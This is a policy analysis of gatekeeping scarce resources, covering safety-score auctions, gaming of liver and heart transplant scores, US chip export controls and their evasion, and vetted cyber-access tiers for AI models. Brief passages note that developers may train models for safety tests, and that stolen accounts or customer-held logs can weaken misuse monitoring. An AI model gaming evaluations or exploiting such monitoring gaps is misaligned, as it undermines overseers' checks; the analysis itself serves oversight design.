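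None of these criteria is a measured risk parameter. The British questions about ethics and due diligence come closest, but they rely on judgement. Not measuring risk is defensible for small awards. An award of 10,000 GPU hours keeps fewer than five chips busy for three months. Even if each chip ran at ten times the rated speed of the A100s used for GPT-4, the total would be about 1.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, roughly a hundredth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A small award could still support fraud or phishing, but Puri's estimates suggest that an applicant refused for that reason could buy enough old hardware for a few thousand dollars. The case for measuring risk gets stronger as awards approach the size of a serious training run.

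### Making safety the price of entry

*Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (Bornstein, Che and colleagues, 2024) proposes an auction in which each developer's bid is the safety of its model. The regulator sets a minimum safety score and announces a reward, such as a tax credit or faster approval. Developers spend money to make their models safer, then submit them. The regulator rejects models below the minimum and pairs the rest at random, and the developer of the safer model in each pair wins the reward. Every model that meets the minimum may be deployed, even if it loses its pairing. Economists call this an all-pay auction because losing bidders don't recover what they spent.

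Unlike an ordinary pass mark, the auction gives a developer a financial reason to exceed the minimum, because extra spending raises its chance of winning the reward. Let *c* be the cost of reaching the minimum, *v* the reward's value to the developer, and *F*(*v*) the share of competitors who value it less. The developer's best total spending is

*c* + *v* × *F*(*v*) − ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>*v*</sup> *F*(*z*) d*z*

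Suppose competitors' valuations are spread evenly between zero and $10 million, and one developer values the reward at $6 million. It expects to beat 60% of the others, so its expected reward is worth $3.6 million. The integral is $1.8 million, so the developer spends $1.8 million more than the minimum requires and expects a net gain of $1.8 million.

The reward can also draw in developers who would otherwise stay out. If a developer must spend $20 million to reach the minimum and deployment is worth $19 million to it, it would stay out under an ordinary pass mark. The auction's expected gain of $1.8 million would make entering worthwhile. In simulations, Bornstein and colleagues found that participation rose by up to about 15% and spending on compliance by up to about 20%. The simulations used assumed distributions of company valuations, and nobody has tried the auction with real developers.

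The result depends on strong assumptions. A single number has to capture safety, so a developer could make up for a dangerous weakness in biology with excellent privacy protection. Developers and the regulator must test on the same kind of data. Higher scores must always cost more, and the same amount of money must buy every developer the same score. Bornstein and colleagues support the assumption that higher scores cost more by training image classifiers on more balanced data. Raising the minority group's share from 5% to 50% cut a measure of unequal error rates from 22.6 to 9.4. This result concerns fairness in image recognition and is weak evidence of how much it costs to stop a model from helping with an attack. Rewarding high scores also makes training for the test more profitable.

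As designed, the auction rations only the reward. A government could adapt it to allocate scarce computing time by giving the safer half of the entrants extra time as their reward. The bidding would then favour the developers who value computing time most, who are likely to be the largest, so small companies might need a separate pool.

### How the MELD score ranks liver patients

Transplant medicine has decades of experience dividing a scarce resource by a measured parameter. Until March 2002, US rules placed liver patients in intensive care ahead of everyone else in their area, regardless of how sick they were. The rules also gave weight to waiting time, so hospitals could gain by listing patients years before they needed a liver. Snyder's *Gaming the Liver Transplant Market* recounts allegations that some of the University of Illinois' supposed intensive-care patients spent weekends at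 home. One was in a restaurant when a liver became available. The university paid a $2 million fine.

The Model for End-Stage Liver Disease (MELD) replaced these criteria with a score that predicts the risk of death within three months. The original formula uses three blood values:

MELD = 3.78 × ln(bilirubin) + 11.2 × ln(INR) + 9.57 × ln(creatinine) + 6.43

Bilirubin rises when the liver fails to clear waste, INR measures how slowly the blood clots, and creatinine rises when the kidneys fail. Patients with higher scores get higher priority. A patient with a bilirubin of 4, an INR of 1.8 and a creatinine of 1 scores 18.

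Snyder compared the 5,221 transplants in the year before the change with the 5,368 in the year after. The share of recipients who came from intensive care fell from 24.4% to 13.4%, although recipients were slightly sicker on average. The share fell from 26.8% to 14.1% in areas with several competing transplant centres, and from 13.8% to 10.4% in areas with only one. This is good evidence that competition had caused much of the unnecessary intensive care, since a change in medical practice alone should have affected both kinds of area about equally.

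Snyder found no sign that the manipulation had sent livers to the wrong people. Competing centres all seem to have moved their sickest patients into intensive care, so the exaggerations roughly cancelled out. The beds and staff were still wasted. Applicants for compute could waste money in the same way if each had to buy an expensive certificate only because its rivals had one.

The MELD score has problems even when no one falsifies the data. Women tend to have lower creatinine than men with equally poor kidney function, so the formula understates their need. The score also measures urgency, not how much a patient will benefit, so a rule that always puts the sickest first will sometimes pass over people who would live longer with the organ. Germany adopted MELD in 2006. *The Effects of MELD-Based Liver Allocation on Patient Survival* reports that at one large Berlin hospital, the average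 score at transplant rose from 15.8 to 20.1 between 2005 and 2012, while five-year survival fell from 79.9% to 60.3%. The number of transplants there also halved, so MELD may not be responsible for the whole decline in survival.

### The German liver scandal

Blood values are harder to fake than a stay in intensive care, but doctors still had to report them, and they could easily cheat by falsely reporting dialysis. Dialysis lowers creatinine artificially, so the rules set creatinine at 4.0 for any patient who has had at least two sessions in the past week, as *Experiences from six years of quality assured Model of End Stage Liver* explains. For the patient with a score of 18, a false record of two sessions would raise the score to 32.

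In 2012 prosecutors examined 26 of 91 cases from 2010 and 2011 at the university hospital in Göttingen, according to *The Silence of Organizations* (Zeier 2021). Auditors then checked all 24 German liver programmes for the same two years and found serious violations at four, including Göttingen and Leipzig, according to DRZE's *Inspections in German Transplantation Centers*. The false entries concerned laboratory results and the need for dialysis, among other things. Because most centres reported honestly, the exaggerations probably did not cancel out as they had in the United States, and they probably put patients at the honest centres at a disadvantage.

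Zeier, a transplant physician, mainly blames the shortage of organs, but also rivalry between centres and strict hierarchies in which staff obeyed the head of department. Personal financial gain was usually not the motive. Doctors could enter their own patients' data in the allocation database, and until 2012 no outside body checked them. Most centres now leave data entry to transplant coordinators, and inspectors can visit without prior suspicion.

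The law was a weak deterrent. A court acquitted the Göttingen surgeon in 2015, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice upheld the acquittal (BGH, 2017), partly because breaking the medical association's allocation guidelines was not in itself a crime. If a gatekeeper relies on applicants' own data, its rules need to include a penalty for false entries from the start.

The loss of trust also hurt honest participants. The number of organs donated in Germany fell by almost 13% in 2012, to 3,917, according to the Associated Press's *Organ donations fall in Germany after scandal* (2013). Donations had already been declining, so the scandal probably explains only part of the fall.

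### The 2018 heart rules

The US rules for donor hearts depend less on blood tests and more on the treatment a patient is receiving. In October 2018 the national transplant network replaced three levels of urgency with six. It gave the second-highest level, status 2, to many patients with a balloon pump, a temporary device that helps the heart circulate blood. In 2016 consultations, commenters had warned that hospitals would use the pump to move patients up the list, because it is easier to insert than other devices. The network responded by tightening the criteria before the rules took effect.

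The share of patients on a balloon pump at the time of transplant then rose from 13% to nearly 40%, according to *Amend Adult Heart Status 2 Mechanical Device Requirements* (Carmack, 2023). *Bridging Over Troubled Waters* (James and Smith, 2024) gives a rise from 7% to 25%. The share of patients with a durable implanted pump, which brought lower priority under the new rules, fell from 41.8% to 21.2%.

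Some of this shift was intended, since a rule that favours patients on temporary devices will give more of them hearts even if no doctor changes any treatment. *The Impact of the New Heart Allocation Policy* separated this effect from changes in doctors' behaviour by sorting 1,606 patients listed before the change into the new levels and comparing them with 1,567 listed afterwards. Status 2 was 14 percentage points more common in the later group, which suggests that doctors changed how they treated or classified people.

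It is less clear whether this was gaming. James and Smith cite a study that found balloon-pump patients were similar before and after the change, and median waiting time fell from 242 days to 78. But balloon-pump patients died on the waiting list at about the same rate as patients one level below, so many probably had too much priority. An analysis of 2,206 balloon-pump listings found that between 65% and 83% had no record of the drug treatment that a stricter rule would require first. The pumps may still have been necessary, because hospitals did not yet have to try the drugs. The network's board approved the stricter rule in December 2023 (OPTN, *Amend Adult Heart Status 2 Mechanical Device Requirements*, 2023).

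A parameter that an applicant can change by buying or doing something is especially easy to game. If an AI programme gave priority to developers with large safety teams, developers would probably enlarge their teams, whether or not their models became safer. For donor hearts, one alternative is a 50-point risk score, which Fatma, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested in *Waitlist mortality risk (US-CRS score) distribution*. The score relies more on laboratory values, but it still counts the use of some devices and so keeps part of the old incentive to use them.

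### When officials can override the score

The heart rules also let hospitals request an exception for patients who don't meet the standard criteria but seem equally urgent. The 2018 reform was meant partly to reduce these requests, but exceptions grew to between 30% and 40% of listings (Ahn, Nakayama and colleagues, 2026, *High Rate of Transplantation Before Review of Status Exception Requests*).

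Their study covered 32,714 requests for 11,508 patients between October 2018 and May 2025. Regional boards approved 96.9% of them. A patient moves up the list as soon as the hospital submits the request, and the board decides afterwards. As a result, 3,007 patients, or 26%, had received a heart before the board received the paperwork. The boards later refused requests for 174 of these patients. Ahn and colleagues could reconstruct the waiting list for 163 of those hearts, and found 11,374 other candidates who might have been offered a heart sooner. Within six weeks, 1.4% of the candidates passed over had died or become too sick for a transplant. Each heart could have helped only one of them, so the number of lives at stake was much smaller than the number of people passed over.

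Unlike a transplanted heart, computing time can be withdrawn partway through an allocation. A gatekeeper could therefore grant urgent exceptions at once, release the time in weekly instalments, and cut off the rest if reviewers refuse the request. Access to a model cannot be withdrawn once the applicant has downloaded its weights, so in that case the review has to come first.

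## Licensing chips and data centres

The United States screens buyers of advanced AI chips before shipment because a chip is hard to recover once it has left the country, whereas a provider can cut off computing time if a customer turns out to be dangerous. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires a licence to send these chips to certain countries and companies. Since 19 November 2026 it has also restricted rental, because a Chinese company that could not buy the chips could still use ones in a data centre in Malaysia, for example, over the internet.

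### How BIS measures a chip

BIS rates chips by *total processing performance* (TPP). The basic step in AI computing is to multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total, which counts as two operations. TPP is the chip's peak number of operations per second, in trillions, times the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 can do about 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is

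989.5 × 16 = 15,832.

The chip is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, and the result is the same. If the rating left out bit length, it would depend on which kind of arithmetic the chip's maker chose to quote.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) puts any chip with a TPP of at least 4,800 in the strictest category. The A100s that trained GPT-4 are just above that, at 312 × 16 = 4,992. The category also covers chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if their performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, is at least 5.92. This second test stops manufacturers from avoiding the category by splitting a powerful chip into smaller ones. A quarter of an H100 would have a TPP of only 3,958, but its density would still be about 19.

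TPP is easy to check because it comes from the manufacturer's performance figures. But it leaves out how fast a chip can read from memory, which often limits how fast it can run a trained model.

### The 12-million threshold

The November rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), adds up the TPP of many chips. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a foreign data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP" to companies from listed places. These are Macau and the more than 20 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. A company counts if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters there. For H100s, the threshold works out at

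12,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 758 chips.

BIS did not translate the figure into hardware, but National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) offers estimates.

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Nvidia GB300 rack of 72 chips | 3,888,000 | 4 |

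This is a small amount of compute for frontier training. If the leaked figures for GPT-4 are right, its 25,000 A100s had an aggregate TPP of about 125 million, ten times the threshold. A customer just under the threshold would need more than two and a half years to repeat that run at the same efficiency. BIS says it wants to stop listed companies from training advanced models, and for that purpose alone 12 million looks very low. The threshold is easier to defend as a limit on running models, which BIS also worries about, and as a precaution against customers who rent from several places at once.

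WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) also calls the threshold low, since the previous rule let companies export more than twice as much without a licence. The comparison is loose because the earlier allowance applied to a year's shipments to one buyer and excluded buyers in arms-embargoed countries, while the new threshold applies to the computing power that listed companies can access at any one time.

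Aggregate TPP is a sum of chip ratings, so it does not depend on how long a customer keeps the chips. A Chinese company that rents 800 H100s for a day (19,200 chip-hours) is over the threshold, while one that rents 700 for a year (6.1 million chip-hours) is under it. A limit on chip-hours would track the total amount of training more closely, but a supplier would not know that total when it shipped the chips.

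BIS also relies on an October 2023 control that requires a licence for chips exported "for an entity" from a listed place. BIS now says this covers a data centre where such a company is the main remote user, with more than 50% of the compute. The two tests apply to different cases. A data centre that rents 600 of its 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company fails the 50% test, although it provides only 9.5 million TPP. One that rents out 800 of its 20,000 H100s fails the new TPP test, although that is only 4% of its chips.

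### Linked sites and hidden customers

BIS combines "linked data centres" when it applies the threshold, so an operator cannot avoid it just by dividing the chips between two buildings. Linked data centres are sites connected, even if only digitally, so that they share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole.

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) points out that the rule does not settle whether an operator must add together the access it gives to separate listed companies. Suppose 20 unrelated Chinese firms each rent 40 H100s. Together they have 12.7 million TPP, which is over the threshold, but each has only about 630,000. BIS should count the firms separately, unless they work together, if it is worried about one company training a powerful model, but it should add them up if it is worried about the total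 computing power available to China.

The supplier must also obtain evidence of the data centre's own checks on its customers, including whether anyone in a listed place directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data centre will not or cannot provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows about a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. This means suppliers gain no advantage by not asking, but the rule can fail to distinguish an honest operator whose contracts keep customers' names confidential from a dishonest one.

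The checks also cover the customers of a data centre's customers. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rule applies when a data centre rents to an unlisted company that trains, or helps to train, models for a listed one or provides models to it. The rule could therefore apply to a data centre that rents to a Singaporean software firm if that firm sells models to a listed client in Shanghai.

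If a data centre imports chips lawfully and later starts serving listed companies above the threshold, BIS treats the change as a new transfer that needs a licence, even if the chips have not moved.

National Law Review notes that the rule does not cover chips in data centres inside the United States, because they have not been exported. A Chinese company can still get the same computing power by using those data centres, although the US government is better able to inspect them.

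### The deadline, the exemption and the five destinations

Data centres that already served listed companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after the rule took effect, to obtain a licence, not just apply for one. The provision does not define its term "significant volume", but BIS apparently means the 12-million figure.

Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) lists among the open questions what happens to a data centre that applies in time but is still waiting for a decision when the 90 days end.

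The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that shops and social networks use to rank products or posts. The system must do nothing else, and anything that generates text, images or code does not qualify. The supplier must report the arrangement to BIS. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the rule's introduction contradicts the exemption by suggesting that data centres serving recommender systems also need a licence after 90 days. The exemption depends on how chips are used, which is harder to check than how many there are, because the same H100s can switch from ranking videos to training a language model.

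The rule separately requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the buyer plans to do with them. BIS considers the risk of chips being diverted to prohibited buyers higher than normal in these countries. Shipments to recipients with a US headquarters or ultimate parent don't need the licence, but the supplier must report these transactions monthly. According to National Law Review (2026), the reports list the parties and their parents, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date.

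### The AI Diffusion Rule

The November rule also formally withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in January 2025 and nobody enforced. The Diffusion Rule required a licence for advanced chips worldwide but made access easier for some buyers, and it put countries into three groups.

Companies from 18 allies, including Britain, Japan and Germany, could generally buy chips without a licence if they certified that they would meet certain conditions. Arms-embargoed countries and Macau stayed under the existing strict controls. Every other country received a fixed allocation of computing power for 2025 to 2027. Orders of up to 26.9 million TPP per customer per year, or about 1,700 H100s, needed no licence.

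A data centre in the middle group could get far more chips if it became a "validated end user" by agreeing to security measures that BIS could verify. The Japan Times' *White House unveils new curbs on exporting Nvidia AI chips* (2025) reported that businesses would also have to accept human rights standards. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, American companies and those from certain allies could get one authorisation to build data centres around the world, while other companies needed a national authorisation.

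Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, said when she announced the rule that it would help keep advanced AI away from adversaries while partner countries continued to benefit. Nvidia called it "unprecedented and misguided" and argued that America wins by sharing its technology, according to Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025). In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The basic security obligations for validated data centres were not due to start until January 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). There is therefore no evidence of whether operators would have improved their security to get more chips, or whether BIS could have checked that they had.

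### Which conditions measured risk

Both rules mix evidence about risk with nationality.

| Condition | Rule | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Total TPP | Both | A rough proxy for what the user could train or run |
| Security at a validated data centre | Diffusion Rule | Risk of theft or diversion |
| Place on the list of 18 allies | Diffusion Rule | Nationality, chosen partly for national export controls |
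| Headquarters of the customer or its parent | Both | Nationality |
| Shipment to one of five countries | November 2026 | Diversion risk, judged for a whole country |
| US headquarters of the recipient there | November 2026 | Nationality |
| Use only for recommendations | November 2026 | Intended use |

Nationality can be some evidence of risk. BIS fears that Chinese military and intelligence services will use advanced AI, and a company in China may be unable to refuse them. But nationality is a coarse measure, and applicants can't improve how they score on it by behaving better. Under the Diffusion Rule, a data centre in India could have earned more chips through better security, but a Chinese company could have done so under either rule only by persuading BIS to grant an individual licence.

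The November rule replaced validated status for data centres with case-by-case review. A secure operator in Thailand may still get a licence, but it no longer knows what level of security would be enough. Diplomacy can also change a country's treatment. Since July 2026, BIS has presumed that it will approve licences for the United Arab Emirates, and some preapproved recipients there need no licence.

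### Chip sales to China from 2022 to 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first restricted advanced chips for China in October 2022. Those limits depended on both processing power and the speed of the connections between chips, so Nvidia slowed the connections to make versions it could still sell there, the A800 and H800. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the limit on connection speed with the limits on TPP and density. It also extended the controls to more countries and to foreign subsidiaries of companies from listed places. In December 2024, BIS added controls on the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need.

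Nvidia responded to the 2023 limits with the H20. The lower of the two controlled categories begins at a TPP of 2,400, or at 1,600 for chips with a density of at least 3.2. The H20 does 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 2,368, 1.3% below the 2,400 limit. Its density is about 2.9, so the 1,600 limit does not apply. Yet it reads from memory faster than an H100, so it is much better at running models than its TPP suggests. NBC Los Angeles' *Trump administration's next wave of China AI chip export rules* describes a pattern in which Nvidia answers each new restriction with a weaker chip that Chinese companies still want.

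In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it would need a licence for the H20 after all. It reversed that decision in the summer, and in August Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from such sales to China in exchange for licences. In December 2025 President Trump said he would also allow sales of the H200, with 25% going to the government. The H200 has the same TPP as an H100, nearly seven times that of the H20 and more than three times the 4,800 limit.

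BIS put the H200 decision into a rule in January 2026. For chips with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory speed, it now reviews licence applications case by case instead of presuming it will refuse them. AMD's MI325X, with a TPP of 20,919, just qualifies. The limit seems to have been set to fit existing chips, unlike the earlier limit that Nvidia designed the H20 to meet.

The exporter must certify that the United States has enough supply, that the buyer has adequate security, and that an independent laboratory in the United States has tested the chip's performance (Federal Register, 2026, summary). Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of those to American customers, and the recipient must screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote use (Federal Register, 2026, full text).

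Some of these conditions, such as the security and screening requirements, concern danger, but others do not. The laboratory test confirms that a chip is no more powerful than its exporter claims, which helps to enforce the limit but does not assess the buyer. The supply certificate and the volume cap mainly protect American customers from shortages. If Nvidia ships 100,000 H200s to American customers, it can ship 50,000 to China, with a total TPP of about 790 million, more than six times that of the GPT-4 cluster. If American sales double, the cap doubles too, even if the risk of selling to China has not fallen.

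The payments don't reduce risk either, because they compensate the Treasury without making any buyer less likely to misuse the chips. They also create a poor incentive for the agency that is supposed to judge danger, since it gets a share of the revenue from every approval and nothing from a refusal.

### The events of November 2026

After the Diffusion Rule lapsed, companies could put chips in data centres near China and use them to serve Chinese customers. BIS had said in a 2009 opinion, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, as Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) recounts. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced American chips.

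Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company with facilities in Malaysia, provides computing power to Chinese companies. US authorities suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The US Commerce Department began investigating in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records in May 2025. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the next month, and the Justice Department later took over a criminal investigation. Megaspeed says that its business is lawful and that it has hired outside lawyers to investigate, according to NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026).

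Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in the week before the rule, after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed. He had personally lobbied Trump to loosen the limits on sales to China. NPR reports that nobody knows whether the relationship influenced his lobbying.

The affair also exposed a dispute inside the government. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused Commerce of acting too late against Megaspeed. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. In its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security made the unusual statement that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed its rule.

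Members of Congress had been asking for something similar. Michael Lawler, a Republican representative from New York, argued that controls on physical chips left China a way to "access our tech through the cloud". His bill to cover remote access passed the House but has not become law. Senators have proposed letting Congress review licences for China, tracking chips after export, and pressing allies to match US restrictions on chipmaking equipment.

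Trump defended a narrower policy on the day of the announcement, saying that existing rules covered only the most advanced chips and that "selling the other chips is a good thing", according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*. The two positions are compatible in principle, since a government can sell weaker chips under licence while restricting the rental of stronger ones. But BIS now reviews both H200 sales to China and large rentals of H200s to Chinese companies case by case, so the difference depends on how it decides the cases.

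The legal basis for the rule is uncertain. WilmerHale points out that BIS supported the House bill, apparently because it thought it needed new powers. BIS now argues that its 2023 control always covered some remote access, and it encourages companies that broke the control to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's claims about earlier data centre projects "contestable". The requirement to get a licence before shipping chips resembles ordinary export control and looks easier to defend in court than the requirement on foreign operators that already own the chips.

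### Ways round the limits

The H20's public specifications are strong evidence that companies design chips just below a limit. Such chips are legal but weaker than the ones the rule restricts, so the limit has had some effect. However, a limit on each chip does not cap the number of chips. Ten thousand H20s have a combined TPP of 23.7 million, about twice the new threshold. The November rule appears not to count them, because it adds up only chips in the controlled categories. A regulator could count every data-centre chip towards the total, and could also add memory speed to the measure, as BIS did in January 2026.

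An obvious way to stay under the 12-million threshold is to split a rental between sites, but the rule is too new for anyone to have measured how often this happens. Morrison Foerster already advises operators with several sites to consider whether BIS would count them together, and whether to separate the computing power that serves listed customers. This may be sensible compliance, but it shows how quickly a threshold affects how a business is designed. Ten unlinked data centres with 11 million TPP each would together offer nearly as much computing power as the GPT-4 cluster. A customer could not easily use them for one large training run, but could use them to run finished models or do many smaller experiments.

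The customer might also connect the sites itself, by renting from two providers that know nothing about each other and exchanging model updates between the sites. Each provider would see only a rental below the threshold. Someone would have to collect reports from both to notice the total, and the November rule requires regular reports only in certain cases.

Evasion through intermediaries has been documented for longer. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote the Diffusion Rule, it cited credible public reports that Chinese companies had used foreign subsidiaries to buy controlled chips. The November rule responds with ownership checks, partly to stop companies from escaping the controls through restructurings and spin-offs. But a week before BIS announced that rule, its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended until January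 2027 the suspension of a separate rule that would apply restrictions on listed companies to their affiliates. Suppliers must therefore look closely at affiliates under the November rule, even though the separate rule's restrictions on affiliates are suspended.

A Chinese company can also design its own chips and have a foreign factory make them. The November rule gives factories fewer ways to treat such chips as uncontrolled, and requires a licence when the designer is not on an approved or authorised list. The rule also affects companies outside China, and Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for Israeli designers that lack approved status.

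Smuggling is the hardest to measure, because successful smugglers leave no record. The Megaspeed case is still only under investigation. The incentive to smuggle depends on the gap between prices in China and elsewhere. Suppose a server costs a smuggler $500,000 abroad and sells for $2 million in China. If the smuggler had no other expenses and lost only the server when caught, the trade would be profitable unless the authorities seized at least three shipments in four. Transport costs and the risk of prison would make it less attractive, but the margin would be wide enough to cover transport and still compensate smugglers well for that risk.

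The rental rule may strengthen the incentive to smuggle chips. National Law Review notes that smuggling made less sense while Chinese companies could apparently rent the same chips abroad legally. If BIS closes that route effectively, some of the demand will move to smuggled chips, and the price in China may rise. Preventing smuggling would then depend more on the licence requirement for the five countries.

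### A visible line or official discretion

All these methods exploit a published limit, but such a limit has practical advantages over letting officials judge each case. A data centre operator can add up its chips and know whether it needs a licence. Lawyers can write the number into contracts. Katten recommends that operators track each customer group's total against the 12 million, forbid resale to listed companies, and reserve the right to audit and suspend customers. Auditors and courts can also check whether an operator exceeded the limit.

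Political concerns can sway officials more easily when they have discretion than when they have a clear limit to apply. If Trump's account of the delay over Megaspeed is right, officials postponed a decision about the company to protect relations with China. Officials may also fail to enforce a clear limit, but that failure is easier to see.

One advantage of discretion is that officials can act against a chip or a customer that complies with the limit but defeats its purpose. The government did this when it required a licence for the H20 in April 2025. The November rule keeps that option by letting BIS notify individual companies that they need a licence for particular shipments.

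The rule therefore sets a clear limit for who has to apply for a licence, but leaves BIS discretion over who gets one. The discretionary part is weaker because BIS has not said what it will consider when it reviews data centre applications, so operators cannot tell how to qualify. BIS could publish a short list of factors, such as the customer's links to the military, the planned use, the operator's security and its record of reporting. The Diffusion Rule's conditions for validated data centres would be a reasonable starting point.

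## Deciding who may use a restricted model

A company that offers a model over the internet keeps the model on its own servers, so it can monitor use, apply different safeguards to different customers, and cut off anyone who misuses the model. Anthropic and OpenAI use this control to run *verified access* programmes, which give users they have vetted a model with fewer safeguards than the public version. The US government also influences who gets the strongest models, through Executive Order 14409 and export controls.

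### Anthropic's three tiers

Until October 2026 Anthropic had two programmes. Project Glasswing gave organisations that secure critical software access to Mythos, and the original Cyber Verification Program relaxed the safeguards on other Claude models for vetted security teams. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced a single programme with three tiers. All three tiers include the same models but differ in how much work the safeguards block.

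Defense Access covers investigating break-ins, analysing malware and checking whether a reported vulnerability is real. An individual applicant shows a government photo ID, may have to take a live selfie, and describes the security work. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. Anthropic aims to decide within two days.

Red Team Access is available only to organisations. It adds authorised break-in tests and the writing of exploits, programs that take advantage of a vulnerability. Instead of certificates and client references, a testing firm can offer a single proof in its own name, such as an industry accreditation or a recent credit in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. The CVE credit looks like the weakest of these. Anthropic (2026) observed in October that finding vulnerabilities is easier than ever, so a find is weaker evidence about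 a firm than it used to be. Anthropic's reviewers can still turn down a firm that has one lucky find and no history.

Specialized Access has the fewest blocks and is for teams that test systems such as power grids, flight operating systems and transfers between banks. Applicants must show that they are authorised to test such systems and list the work that Red Team Access doesn't let them do. Anthropic reviews each application with the US government and sets no target date.

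Help Net Security reports that members of Project Glasswing moved into this top tier without a new review for the models they already used. Glasswing included power and water companies, but Anthropic now tells most critical infrastructure operators that Defense Access is enough for them. A utility that joined Glasswing in June may therefore face fewer blocks than an identical utility that applies today.

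Anthropic prohibits extortion, mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks and election interference in every tier, and real-time blocks still stop Red Team users from deploying ransomware. The programme does not change the biology safeguards.

### Security controls and data retention

An attacker could gain access through an honest firm with careless security, so applicants for every tier must attest that they use multi-factor authentication and replace their API keys (the passwords that let programs use the model) at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, Defense Access will also require a login method that resists phishing and will no longer accept long-lived keys. Red Team applicants must already have such a login, as well as background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outbound network traffic. Specialized Access adds single sign-on and malware protection.

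Anthropic also caps the number of users at 75 for Red Team Access and 25 for Specialized Access. If each user's account has a one in 1,000 chance of being stolen in a given year, an organisation with 75 users has about a 7% chance of at least one stolen account, and an organisation with 25 users has about a 2.5% chance. Defense Access has no default cap. With 1,000 users the chance would be 63%, which is one reason to keep more of the blocks in place for Defense Access.

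Enrolled customers must normally let Anthropic keep their prompts and the model's responses, for 30 days in the case of Mythos. Many regulated firms preferred an arrangement in which Anthropic discarded the data after analysing it. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, the company ended that arrangement for its most capable models, starting with Fable 5, to detect misuse. Its safeguards look for patterns across many requests, which is hard if the data has been deleted.

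Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which some customers are testing, is a compromise. The customer stores the data in its own cloud account, automated systems check it, and any warning goes to the customer. Nobody at Anthropic reads the data. This should work well against a thief or a rogue employee, but it would do little about an organisation that misuses the model, because that organisation would receive the warnings itself. Anthropic would have to be more certain of a customer using this system before granting it access, since Anthropic would have less chance to discover a mistake later.

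Anthropic also has to stop approved customers from passing the access on. A security firm's staff may use Claude for clients if Anthropic approves that service separately, the staff review the results, and clients never see the model's raw output. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let outside customers prompt the model themselves.

### OpenAI's Daybreak

Daybreak is OpenAI's name for its cybersecurity products and their access programme. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as malware analysis and incident response, while Daybreak Red is for advanced, authorised security assessments and controlled vulnerability research. Individual adults, companies and governments can apply for Blue. Red is open only to approved businesses and enterprises. OpenAI says it may make exceptions for a few individuals, but nobody can apply for one.

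Unlike Anthropic's tiers, Daybreak's also determine which models a user gets with fewer refusals. Blue users get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but OpenAI relaxes GPT-6.2 Astra's standard safeguards only for Red users. Red organisations may also use GPT-5.6 Cyber, a specialised model, but need another approval and a verified security setup for GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI can therefore demand more evidence for a stronger model without rechecking everybody who uses the older ones. Anthropic's arrangement is simpler, but a user who qualified when Mythos 5.1 was the strongest model can get the next one with the same approval.

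Approved Daybreak users keep the standard safeguards until they or an administrator turn the programme on. This prevents some accidents, but someone who stole a suitable account could also turn it on.

OpenAI warns that a contract or purchase alone does not guarantee access. It considers the applicant's identity, the intended use, the risk, and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". Because that last factor concerns benefit, a safe two-person company could lose out to a bank that protects more people. This is reasonable if OpenAI has to ration access, which it describes as limited, but a rejected applicant can't tell whether OpenAI thought it dangerous or unimportant.

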